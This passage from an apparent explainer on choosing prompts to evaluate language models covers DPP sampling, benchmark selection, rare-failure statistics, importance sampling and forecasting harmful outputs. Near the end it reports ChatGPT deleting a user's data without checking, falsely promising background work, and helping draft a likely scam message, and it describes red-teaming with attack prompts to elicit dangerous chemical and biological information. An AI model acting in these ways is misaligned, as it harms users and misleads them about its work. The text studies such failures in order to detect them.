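Step 1 is the slow part. It takes on the order of N³ operations, or about 230 trillion for a pool of 61,000 prompts. If the similarities are dot products of embeddings with D dimensions, a shortcut does the same work on a D × D table. With 1,000 dimensions and a suite of 100 prompts, the total falls to roughly 70 billion operations. Other samplers, such as the one in *Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items* (2020), avoid processing the whole pool. The shortcut's kernel also limits the suite to D prompts, because at most D arrows can point in independent directions in D dimensions,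 and any larger set has a determinant of zero.

Many people who use DPPs skip the random draw and look for the single set with the largest determinant. Finding it exactly is too slow for large pools, so they use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the prompt that increases the determinant most. Its known guarantee is weak. According to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, the best determinant can be up to (k!)² times as large as the one the algorithm finds, which is a factor of 36 for a set of three prompts and about 13 trillion for a set of ten.

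A random draw and a greedy search can give very different suites from the same kernel. The previous section's example had 14 prompts on a line: a dense group of ten, a small group of three and a stray. Suppose that the similarity of two prompts is e^(−distance/10), and that the tester wants three of them. This is how many come from each part of the line:

| Method | Dense group | Small group | Stray |
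|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, on average | 2.14 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 3-DPP draw, on average | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Greedy maximisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The DPP shifts the mix only slightly towards unusual prompts. The greedy search chooses the prompts at 0, 17 and 27, the same set that the independent-set method chose in the previous section. Although this is the most likely set, the 3-DPP draws it less than 1% of the time. Results for greedy sets are therefore weak evidence of how well random DPP draws work.

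### Unbiased estimates from a random draw

Loonis and Mary (2015), in *Determinantal sampling designs*, studied DPPs as a way to draw survey samples. For an ordinary DPP, the inclusion probabilities come from a second table, K = L(L + I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chance πᵢ of drawing prompt i, and the chance πᵢⱼ of drawing both i and j, are

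πᵢ = Kᵢᵢ and πᵢⱼ = KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ − Kᵢⱼ²

The subtracted term is never negative, so no two prompts appear together more often than they would if the tester included each one independently.

These formulas do not carry over to most k-DPPs. In the three-prompt pool, they give the tax question a 50% chance and each letter a 37% chance, which is correct when the size of the suite can vary. The right figures for a 2-DPP are the earlier 91% and 54%. A tester can calculate them from the steps of the sampling algorithm:

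πᵢ = Σₙ cₙ vₙ(i)²

Here cₙ is the overall chance that step 2 keeps eigenvector n, and vₙ(i) is that eigenvector's entry for prompt i. Using Kᵢᵢ for a k-DPP would bias the estimate.

With the correct probabilities, the tester can use the reweighted average from the first section. Suppose a model fails only on the tax question, so its true failure rate is 33%. The unweighted failure rate on a two-prompt suite would average 46%, because the tax question appears so often. The reweighted estimate is 36.5% in the 91% of draws that include the question and zero in the rest, which averages to 33%.

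The greedy set has no such correction. It would contain the tax question and, if ties go to the prompt listed first, the nurse's letter, so the teacher's letter would have no chance of selection. A model that failed only on the teacher's letter would have a measured failure rate of 0% however often the tester repeated the procedure, and no weights on the other two results could change that. The tester could use the result on the nurse's letter for both letters, as cluster weights do, but that assumes the model handles them equally well.

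A tester can have repulsion without giving unusual prompts extra weight. Loonis and Mary prove that a DPP of fixed size exists for any set of inclusion probabilities that add up to a whole number. In principle, every prompt could have an equal chance of selection, or crisis prompts could have ten times the chance of others. Their construction puts the pool in a single order and spreads the sample along it. Finding the best design for several characteristics at once is much harder, and they report that existing optimisation algorithms fail on large populations.

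### When repulsion improves precision

An unbiased estimate can still vary a lot from one draw to the next. For an ordinary DPP, the variance of the estimated number of failures in the pool is

Σᵢ yᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ²/(πᵢπⱼ)

where yᵢ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the variance that independent selection with the same probabilities would give. The second sum is the effect of repulsion. It cannot be negative when the outcomes are 0 and 1, so repulsion never makes the estimate less precise than independent selection.

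This guarantee does not hold when the tester compares two models prompt by prompt, because the difference in their results can be −1, 0 or 1. If model A does better on one prompt and model B does better on a similar one, the product of the two differences is negative, and repulsion between the prompts increases the variance. A DPP that helps to estimate one model's failure rate can therefore make the gap between two models harder to measure.

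Independent selection is also an easy standard to beat, since its sample size varies. A tester would more often consider a simple random sample of fixed size, and compared with that, a DPP can do better or worse. These are the standard errors for a suite of two prompts from the three-prompt pool, in percentage points:

| Prompts on which the model fails | Simple random sample | Reweighted 2-DPP draw |
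|---|---|---|
| Both letters | 23.6 | 17.3 |
| Tax question only | 23.6 | 10.3 |
| One letter only | 23.6 | 30.5 |

The DPP helps when the two letters have the same outcome, because drawing both would waste a place in the suite, but it does harm when their outcomes differ. We can expect such differences because, as the previous section explained, embeddings can place a safe prompt and a dangerous one close together.

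Loonis and Mary also show that an estimate from a DPP has no error only if the design amounts to stratified sampling, with a fixed number of prompts from each stratum, and the ratio of outcome to inclusion probability is constant within each stratum. They searched numerically for the best designs in populations of up to 40. The best design was stratified when it had to suit one known characteristic, with equal inclusion probabilities and strata of equal size, but generally not when it had to suit several. A DPP is thus most useful when a tester wants to spread prompts over many features at once, because stratifying on all of them quickly produces too many strata.

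Using many features also weakens the effect, because it means working in many dimensions. *Monte Carlo with Determinantal Point Processes* (Bardenet and Hardy, 2016) presents a DPP for estimating the average of a smooth function over a d-dimensional cube. The variance of its estimate from n points shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 + 1/d), compared with 1/n for independent points. With 100 times as many points, the typical error of independent sampling falls by a factor of 10. With the DPP, it falls by a factor of 100 in one dimension, 32 in two, 12.6 in ten and only 10.02 in 1,000.

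Text embeddings often have that many dimensions, although the prompts in a pool may vary mainly along a few of them. The result also concerns a particular DPP on a continuous space and requires a smooth function. A model's chance of failure might change smoothly between similar prompts, but each graded answer still passes or fails partly by luck, and spreading out the prompts doesn't remove that luck.

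Loonis and Mary give formulas for estimating the standard error from a single sample, which is not possible with a greedily chosen set. The formulas divide by the probability that two prompts are both selected, so they become unstable for near-copies and fail for exact copies. Removing exact duplicates before sampling, and recording how many copies each prompt had, prevents the failure but not the instability.

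### Greedy determinants on 35 benchmarks

The largest comparison so far is the study by Yao and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, which favoured facility location. They had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer the prompts in 35 benchmarks covering tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. They then measured how closely each method's 70 to 200 prompts reproduced the models' scores on the full benchmarks.

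All their DPP methods used the greedy algorithm, with several versions of the kernel. The cosine kernel measures the angle between two embeddings. The covariance kernel subtracts the pool's average embedding, which removes what all the prompts have in common, and then takes dot products.

The main measure was the relative error in a model's score on each capability, averaged over the five capabilities. If a model's true score in mathematics is 50% and the selected prompts give 43%, the relative error is 0.14. The table shows this average for four suite sizes.

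| Method | 80 prompts | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| Random | 0.213 | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| k-means | 0.254 | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.141 |
| Greedy DPP, covariance kernel | 0.266 | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| k-center | 0.290 | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| Greedy DPP, cosine kernel | 0.405 | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.395 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.684 |

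With 80 prompts, random selection beat every text-based diversity method in the table except facility location. With 160 or more, the covariance DPP had a lower error than random selection, and over the full range of sizes its error was the closest to facility location's. The cosine DPP performed poorly at every size. The choice of kernel mattered more than the choice between the covariance DPP and random selection.

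The gaps between the middle methods are uncertain. At 80 prompts, the standard errors were 0.022 for random selection and 0.046 for the covariance DPP, so the difference between them could be chance. The standard errors come from three groups of six models, and a greedy method chooses nearly the same prompts for every group, so they barely reflect how much its results could change with a different selection. The study tested 27 suite sizes, but these are not independent tests because neighbouring sizes probably share many prompts.

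The error in a model's overall score, averaged over the benchmarks, was lower because errors in different capabilities partly cancelled. With 80 prompts, it was 0.050 for facility location, 0.077 for the covariance DPP and 0.084 for random selection. With 200 prompts, a DPP variant that also accounted for the unselected prompts had a slightly lower error than facility location, 0.048 against 0.053.

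### Where facility location's lead comes from

Facility location had two advantages over its rivals. The researchers used the scores of 12 models in each round to tune how many similarities it kept, while the DPP kernels had no comparable setting. They also stratified it by preventing it from matching prompts across benchmarks, which they did not do for the other methods. According to Yao and colleagues, most of the DPP variants may have done badly because they drew heavily on a single benchmark. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a stratified DPP would have performed.

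To check how much the stratification mattered, they also ran facility location without it. This version still clearly beat random selection at every suite size, so stratification cannot explain the whole lead.

The target may explain much of the rest. The full score gives all 35 benchmarks equal weight, although MMLU has 14,042 prompts and each edition of AIME has 30. A simple random sample draws from each benchmark in proportion to its size. By the published sizes, a random suite of 80 prompts would include about 34 from MMLU and MMLU-Pro but only about two from all six mathematics benchmarks. On average, it would include no prompts from 17 of the 35 benchmarks. Any method that spreads its choices across subjects therefore has an advantage on this target, even if it picks prompts within a subject no better than chance.

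The study did not include a stratified random sample, which would be a fairer baseline. With two or three random prompts from each benchmark, a suite of 80 would contain about 14 on mathematics, and its results would estimate the equally weighted score without bias. Without that comparison, the results are stronger evidence for spreading a small suite across benchmarks than for facility location itself. They also don't show whether the method predicts failures in use, because the target is a set of benchmark scores.

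Yao and colleagues tried replacing the text embeddings with ones learned from models' past results. With 80 prompts, this raised facility location's overall error from 0.050 to 0.141. The learned similarities changed considerably depending on which 12 models supplied the results, so 18 models were apparently too few to learn from.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) also found little benefit from a greedy DPP in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. They predicted whether a model's answer was correct partly from how the model had done on the 20 most similar questions in a reference set. They expected a varied reference set to be more informative, so they chose it with a greedy version of a k-DPP, but this was only slightly better than choosing the questions uniformly at random. They kept the method because they needed the embeddings anyway and it added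 little computation. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives no figures for the comparison and a good reference set need not be a good evaluation suite.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

The same mathematics can select benchmarks instead of prompts. A developer can run a new model on a few benchmarks and predict its scores on the others from the correlations among earlier models' scores. One way to choose the few is to maximise their entropy, which measures the joint uncertainty of their scores. If the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution, this means maximising the determinant of the chosen benchmarks' correlation matrix. Greedy entropy selection is then a greedy DPP with correlations as similarities.

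Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compared this with facility location and with explained variance, which picks the benchmarks that would predict all the others best if the estimated correlations were exact. The tests used 11 tables of published scores. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain for models left out of the selection. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than each benchmark's average. These are the results with five selected benchmarks:

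| Scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB, 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards combined, 114 benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, 49 benchmarks | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 of 32 comparisons across all 11 tables and several selection sizes, and never significantly worse. Its advantage over random selection was largest when the budget allowed only one or a few benchmarks. On MMLU, even five subjects chosen at random did well because the subjects are strongly correlated. In BenchPress, too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well, and no method was significantly better than random selection.

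Smola illustrates entropy's weakness with an invented collection of benchmarks that includes three nearly identical chemistry tests and one outlier that correlates with nothing. After choosing a chemistry test, greedy entropy adds the outlier because that test predicts it worst, even though the outlier doesn't help predict any other benchmark. Facility location instead adds a benchmark that can stand in for several others. In Smola's words, "diversity within the selected set is not coverage of the rest". The determinant computed over individual prompts has the same limitation, because it depends only on the selected prompts.

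A preference for outliers can also favour faulty benchmarks. Smola simulated contamination, in which some models have seen a benchmark's questions during training, by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark by a fifth of its range. On MTEB, entropy selection placed the altered benchmark among its first five choices in 90% of the trials, while facility location never did. Entropy selection favours benchmarks whose scores are hard to predict from the others, and the alteration made the scores harder to predict.

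An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended a different measure, mutual information, which is how much knowing the selected scores reduces uncertainty about the others. The revised paper withdraws that advice. Mutual information had beaten entropy for small selections only because all benchmarks tie at entropy's first step, so rounding errors determined which one it chose. Yao and colleagues' test of whole-benchmark selection had the same problem, so it overstates entropy's disadvantage when only one benchmark is chosen. Smola broke the ties with explained variance and found that entropy still did worse on larger selections.

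Facility location also depends on which targets the developer chooses for it to cover. Smola repeated the selection while hiding one group of related benchmarks at a time, such as one type of MTEB task. On MTEB and the combined leaderboards, the selected benchmarks predicted the hidden group no better than randomly chosen ones did. Adding the hidden group's past scores to the targets raised R² on MTEB from 0.668 to 0.707, even though the method still could not select any benchmark from that group.

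## Finding rare, safety-relevant failures

A simple random sample often misses rare failures altogether. If a kind of prompt makes up a share p of the traffic, the chance that n random prompts include none of that kind is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Crisis prompts are 0.1% of the fictional chatbot's traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains none of them 37% of the time. Model A fails on one crisis prompt in five, so the crisis prompts it fails on are only 0.02% of traffic, and the sample misses all of those 82% of the time. A diverse suite might include ten crisis prompts, which would reveal at least one failure 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

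The same formula limits how high the failure rate could be when n random prompts produce no failures. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a thousand random prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule doesn't apply to prompts chosen for diversity, because their proportions don't match real use.

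Suppose something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations, roughly the scale of Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation, would have a 10% chance of containing one case. For a 95% chance, the tester would need 30 million. Yet *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a failure in one message in 10 million would occur about 250 times a day. The paper's method estimates how often a single fixed prompt leads to a rare output when the model answers it many times, which is a different problem.

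Grading errors also matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000, a million replies will produce about ten false alarms and probably no real failures, so somebody has to read everything the grader flags.

### Rare prompts, rare failures and severe harm

A failure can be rare because few users send the prompt that causes it. Few people write to the chatbot in a crisis, but model A often fails when they do. A failure can also be rare on common prompts, such as when a model invents a qualification in one cover letter in 10,000. Choosing varied prompts helps find the crisis failures. But if the invented qualifications occur at random, only the number of responses matters, so a thousand varied cover letter requests and a thousand similar ones would each have about a 10% chance of revealing one.

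Severity is a separate matter. Neither a prompt's frequency nor its distance from other prompts shows how much harm a bad answer would do.

Even when dangerous prompts are rare, diversity sampling helps only if the embedding separates them from other prompts. Suppose a tester sorts the chatbot's traffic into 100 clusters and draws ten prompts from each. If the crisis prompts have their own cluster, the suite has an 89% chance of revealing a crisis failure. If they instead make up one in 20 prompts in a cluster about stress and sleep that holds 2% of the traffic, the chance falls to 10%. A simple random sample of 1,000 prompts would have an 18% chance, because it would include about 20 prompts from that cluster instead of ten.

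Either way, the other 990 prompts come from other clusters, and many will be odd but harmless. A tester who can already recognise crisis prompts would do better to label them and reserve places for them, as in stratified sampling. Diversity sampling is more useful for dangers that nobody has thought to label.

### The debate in software testing

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether to spread tests over different kinds of input or draw them at random. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tests some from each. In random testing, the tester draws from the whole range of inputs, ideally as often as users send them. If θ is the program's overall failure rate, n random tests reveal at least one failure with probability

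1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If class i has a failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the probability for partition testing is

1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

where Π means that the terms for all the classes are multiplied together.

Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods in 1984 and found little difference. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) repeated and extended their simulations. In the original design, each class had a 2% chance of being one that fails almost every time, and otherwise failed less than 5% of the time. With 25 classes and one test in each, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time, against 66% for 25 random tests. The gap was small even though this design should favour partition testing, since a single test is nearly certain to expose a class that almost always fails. Duran and Ntafos calculated that 32 random tests would do as well as the 25 partition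 tests, and the random tests may take less work because nobody has to devise the classes.

The gap was small partly because the failing classes were not especially rare. Suppose inputs fall into K classes equally often and one class always fails. Partition testing with one test per class always finds the failure, and K random tests still find it at least 63% of the time. Partition testing's advantage grows when the failing class is much rarer than the others. When Hamlet and Taylor gave classes with high failure rates a smaller share of the inputs, the effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing fell from 90% to as low as 77%. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely, which is why ten crisis prompts can do so much better than 1,000 random ones.

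After Hamlet and Taylor, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defended partition testing, arguing that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) describes a later shift towards proportional testing, where each class gets tests in proportion to its share of the inputs. If those proportions give every class a whole number of tests, proportional testing is at least as likely to find a failure as the same number of random tests, wherever the failures are. But the gain can be very small. A proportional suite of 1,000 prompts for the chatbot always contains one crisis prompt, which raises the chance of finding a crisis failure from 18% with random testing to 20%.

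The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish looking for failures, which calls for unusual inputs, from gaining confidence in everyday performance, which calls for typical ones. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million random tests without a failure. If the tester instead divides the inputs into 100 classes and runs one test in each, and all of them pass, they can be highly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. But Hamlet and Taylor also regard this method, partition testing, as the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that they would otherwise first appear in use.

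To find failures, they propose "suspicion testing", which means testing most heavily where there is reason to expect trouble. Their examples include code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code changed late in the project. For a chatbot, a tester might concentrate on new features or on topics that worry the people who trained it. Once developers have fixed the failures these tests expose, passing the same tests is weak evidence about the rest of the system's behavior.

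### Finding failures without improving reliability

A method that finds many failures may still do little to make a system more reliable. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) calculated how often a program would still fail after its developers had fixed every failure the tests revealed. If the program has a single group of failing inputs, targeted testing is better than the same number of random tests when each targeted test is more likely than a random one to hit that group.

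The result is less obvious with several groups. In one of their examples, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs. One large group accounts for 1 percentage point of this and five small groups for 0.1 points each. The developers want to reduce the failure rate to 1% or less, so they must fix either the large group or all five small ones. They can run six tests. The targeted tester runs one in each of six parts of the input range, each containing one group, and always has only a 1% chance of finding the large one.

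| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Targeted, certain to find each small group | 100% | 100% |
| Targeted, 70% chance of finding each small group | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Targeted, 50% chance of finding each small group | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Targeted, certain to find four small groups, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

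A targeted tester with a 50% chance of finding each small group almost always finds something to fix, but reaches the goal less often than a random tester, because the random tester has six chances to hit the large group and the targeted tester has only one. On average, the targeted tester still leaves a slightly lower failure rate, 1.24% compared with 1.44% for the random tester.

These calculations weigh failures only by how often they occur, not by how severe they are, though Frankl and colleagues note that testers could apply the analysis to each level of severity separately. If the large group consists of formatting errors and a small one consists of replies that encourage suicide, the targeted tester may do far more good. The analysis also assumes that every fix removes a whole group of failures and causes no new ones. That is optimistic for a language model, because retraining it on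 one kind of prompt can change its answers to other kinds.

Frankl and colleagues think that when failures are very rare, only targeted testing offers some hope of improving the program further, because random tests would almost never trigger them. But targeted tests cannot show how reliable the program has become, even if they have made it extremely reliable.

### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing is a compromise between random and diverse selection. The tester draws a few candidates at random, measures each one's distance to the nearest input already tested, and runs the one with the greatest distance. The tester then repeats the process with new candidates. The method resembles k-center, but it considers only a few random candidates at each step, so it is less likely to choose every outlier in the pool.

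Choosing diverse inputs works best if failing inputs lie close together. When an input passes, its neighbours will then probably pass too, so it makes sense to test inputs farther away.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tried the method on 46 prompt templates. A prompt template is a fixed instruction, such as a request to classify a text, with blanks for the user's input. They ran the templates on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini with inputs from public benchmarks. They scored each testing order from 0 to 100 by how early it revealed the failures, so a random order scores about 50.

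The most successful distance measure in the adaptive method used file compression instead of embeddings. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of x and y joined together, the distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two similar texts compress well together because the second repeats much of the first, so the distance between them is small. The average score with this measure was 53.5, about 7% higher than the 49.9 for a random order. On a task about following directions, the score rose from 48.3 to 82.6. But the method did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, and on one logic task the score fell from 49.9 to 35.6.

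Sentence embeddings did not significantly improve results overall. They helped on some tasks, such as sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, but on an object-counting task they lowered the score from 50.6 to 26.1. The compression measure did well on inputs whose meaning is hard to capture in an embedding, such as strings of brackets. The tester would need to know in advance which measure suits the task, and Yoon and colleagues leave that problem for future research.

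They also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the model had passed. The method then no longer avoids inputs similar to known failures, which is useful because several similar failures can show a developer what is going wrong. This change improved the score on 32 of the 46 tasks with the compression measure, but only by about 1% on average.

The study is limited evidence that the method would help with safety testing. The failures were wrong answers on benchmark questions, and all counted equally in the score. The method can reveal more failures early in a batch of questions, but the study does not show that it finds dangerous failures that occur once in 100,000 requests. Each choice of question also depends on the earlier ones, so the tester has no simple way to calculate each question's chance of being selected and use it to estimate a failure rate.

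### Sampling towards failures and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets the tester concentrate on likely failures and still estimate how often they occur. The tester draws from a new distribution Q, called the proposal, instead of the original distribution P, and gives each result a weight of P/Q:

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the model fails on prompt xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The formula makes the same kind of correction as reweighting by inclusion probability, but for repeated draws from a distribution. The estimate is right on average as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every prompt on which the model could fail.

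Suppose the tester wants to know how often the chatbot's users encounter a crisis failure. With 1,000 random prompts, the estimate has a standard error of 0.045 percentage points, more than twice the true rate of 0.02%. If the tester instead draws half of the sample from crisis prompts, each crisis prompt gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the standard error falls to about 0.002 points, a tenth of the rate. A random sample would need about 555,000 prompts to be as precise.

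A proposal that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. With the same 1,000 draws, the standard error of the overall failure rate would rise from 0.39 to 0.54 percentage points, because only half of the draws would come from the other 99.9% of traffic.

The ideal proposal would draw only prompts on which the model fails, in proportion to how often users send them. The tester doesn't know that distribution in advance but can try to learn it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate with a standard error one-tenth its size would require a random sample of about 10 million prompts.

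Kim and colleagues used nine templates of school mathematics problems, each with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were far from evenly spread. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, occurred when a certain fraction in the problem was 2/7. The researchers exploited such patterns with the cross-entropy method:

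1. Start with a proposal in which every value for every blank is equally likely.
2. Draw a set of problems from the proposal, run the model and keep the problems on which it fails.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q and calculate how often each value occurs among the failures.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those proportions. If there were no failures, leave it unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in all, then use the resulting proposal for importance sampling.

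Before the last step, they mix the original distribution back into the proposal:

(1 − λ)Q + λP

This is a defensive mixture, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. It can draw every possible problem, including those that the learned proposal would almost never draw. It also caps every weight at 1/λ, so when λ is 0.1, no single failure can count for more than ten ordinary draws.

The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed 156 times as many draws as the method to get an equally narrow confidence interval. For the same λ of 0.1 and the largest number of answers tested per problem, the median gain across the 17 reported pairs of model and template was 4.6, and all but the largest were between 1 and about 17. In one case the method saved nothing. It works poorly when failures are spread evenly, because there is no small region to concentrate on.

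The definition of failure also affected the results. The models answered each problem several times, and failed if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie. This removes random slips and leaves the consistent errors, which are easier to target. The 156-fold gain came from a vote over 16 answers. With eight answers the gain was 2.75-fold, and with four it was 1.06-fold. Most chatbot users see only one answer, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well in that case. The published gains also come from the best settings in each comparison, but a tester would have to choose the settings without knowing the results.

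Even so, the estimates showed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, three models were all more than 99.9% reliable, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. For pairs with no failures in a million draws, the upper end of the 99% interval was 0.00053%, or about 1 in 190,000.

User prompts are harder to handle than templates because they have no fixed list of blanks to adjust. A tester could instead learn which topics, languages or clusters contain the most failures and sample from them more often. The gain would depend on how well those groupings separated failures from successes.

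### When the proposal misses a group of failures

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, and the learning stage finds only one of them. The other affects one prompt in 100,000, and the learned proposal almost never draws it. With λ = 0.1, about 1,000 of 10,000 final draws come from the original distribution, and the chance that those 1,000 include a failure of the second kind is only about 1%.

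In the other 99% of cases, that failure contributes nothing to the estimate, and the standard error does not reflect the omission. In the 1% where it appears, a single failure with a weight of ten adds 0.1 percentage points, which is 100 times its true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the evaluation only once.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, discuss an extreme version of this problem. In their experiments, the rare event is a small language model choosing one particular word or word fragment next, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, methods that search through possible inputs often find none that trigger the event, so they estimate its probability as exactly zero.

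Their alternative, adaptive multilevel splitting, divides a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten passes each level, the chance of passing six levels is one in a million. At each level, the algorithm discards the cases that fell short, copies those that got further, and varies the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations, the internal numbers that the model computes from its input, instead of to text. Activations can be changed gradually, but the tester needs access to the model's internals, and the estimate depends on an approximate description of which activations normally occur.

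The best method depends partly on which mistake is worse. An underestimate can hide a real danger, and an overestimate can raise false alarms or draw attention away from other problems. Parulekar and Liu's method often did best when they penalised both mistakes about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

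### Users' reactions as a signal

Once a product is in use, users' replies can help identify failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset or frustrated. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the cases by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

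Some of the failures became visible only through the user's reaction. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

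Reading only flagged conversations saves time if violations are twice as common in them, but it misses most violations if few conversations are flagged. Suppose that 10% of conversations are flagged for worsening mood, and that 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. Reading 1,000 flagged conversations would reveal about 40 violations, compared with about 20 in 1,000 unflagged ones. But the flagged group would contain only 18% of all violations. To estimate the overall rate, the company would also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations and weight each group's rate by its share of all conversations.

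Some serious failures may also leave the user happy. Somebody who gets help with a fraud, or whose false beliefs the model confirms, has no reason to complain. Sheahan describes one conversation in which the user wanted help with a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch, since the search found the conversation only because the pleas in the message read like the user's own distress. The method also needs real conversations with the model, so it cannot find failures in a new model that nobody has used yet.

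### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Evaluators can sometimes predict a failure before it appears in any sampled response. The same prompt can produce different replies, so one that usually leads to a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A small sample can show how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

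Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, and extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of prompts. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

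In a made-up example, −log p falls by a third at each step:

| Level exceeded by one prompt in | −log p | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

None of the prompts in a sample of 1,000 would be likely to produce a harmful reply on a single try. But the forecast suggests that a sample of 100,000 would include a prompt with a nearly 2% chance of producing one.

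The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With one reply to each prompt, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a chance of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low gives a false sense of security. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

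Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which the researchers could calculate directly. A real safety test would have to count every harmful answer, however the model worded it. In a smaller experiment, they estimated this total probability by generating at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checking them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But the method is meant to save effort, and generating at least a million replies is a lot of work. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing it by stopping early on prompts that seem unlikely to be among the riskiest.

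The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to search. The researchers compared spending a fixed budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer prompts from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

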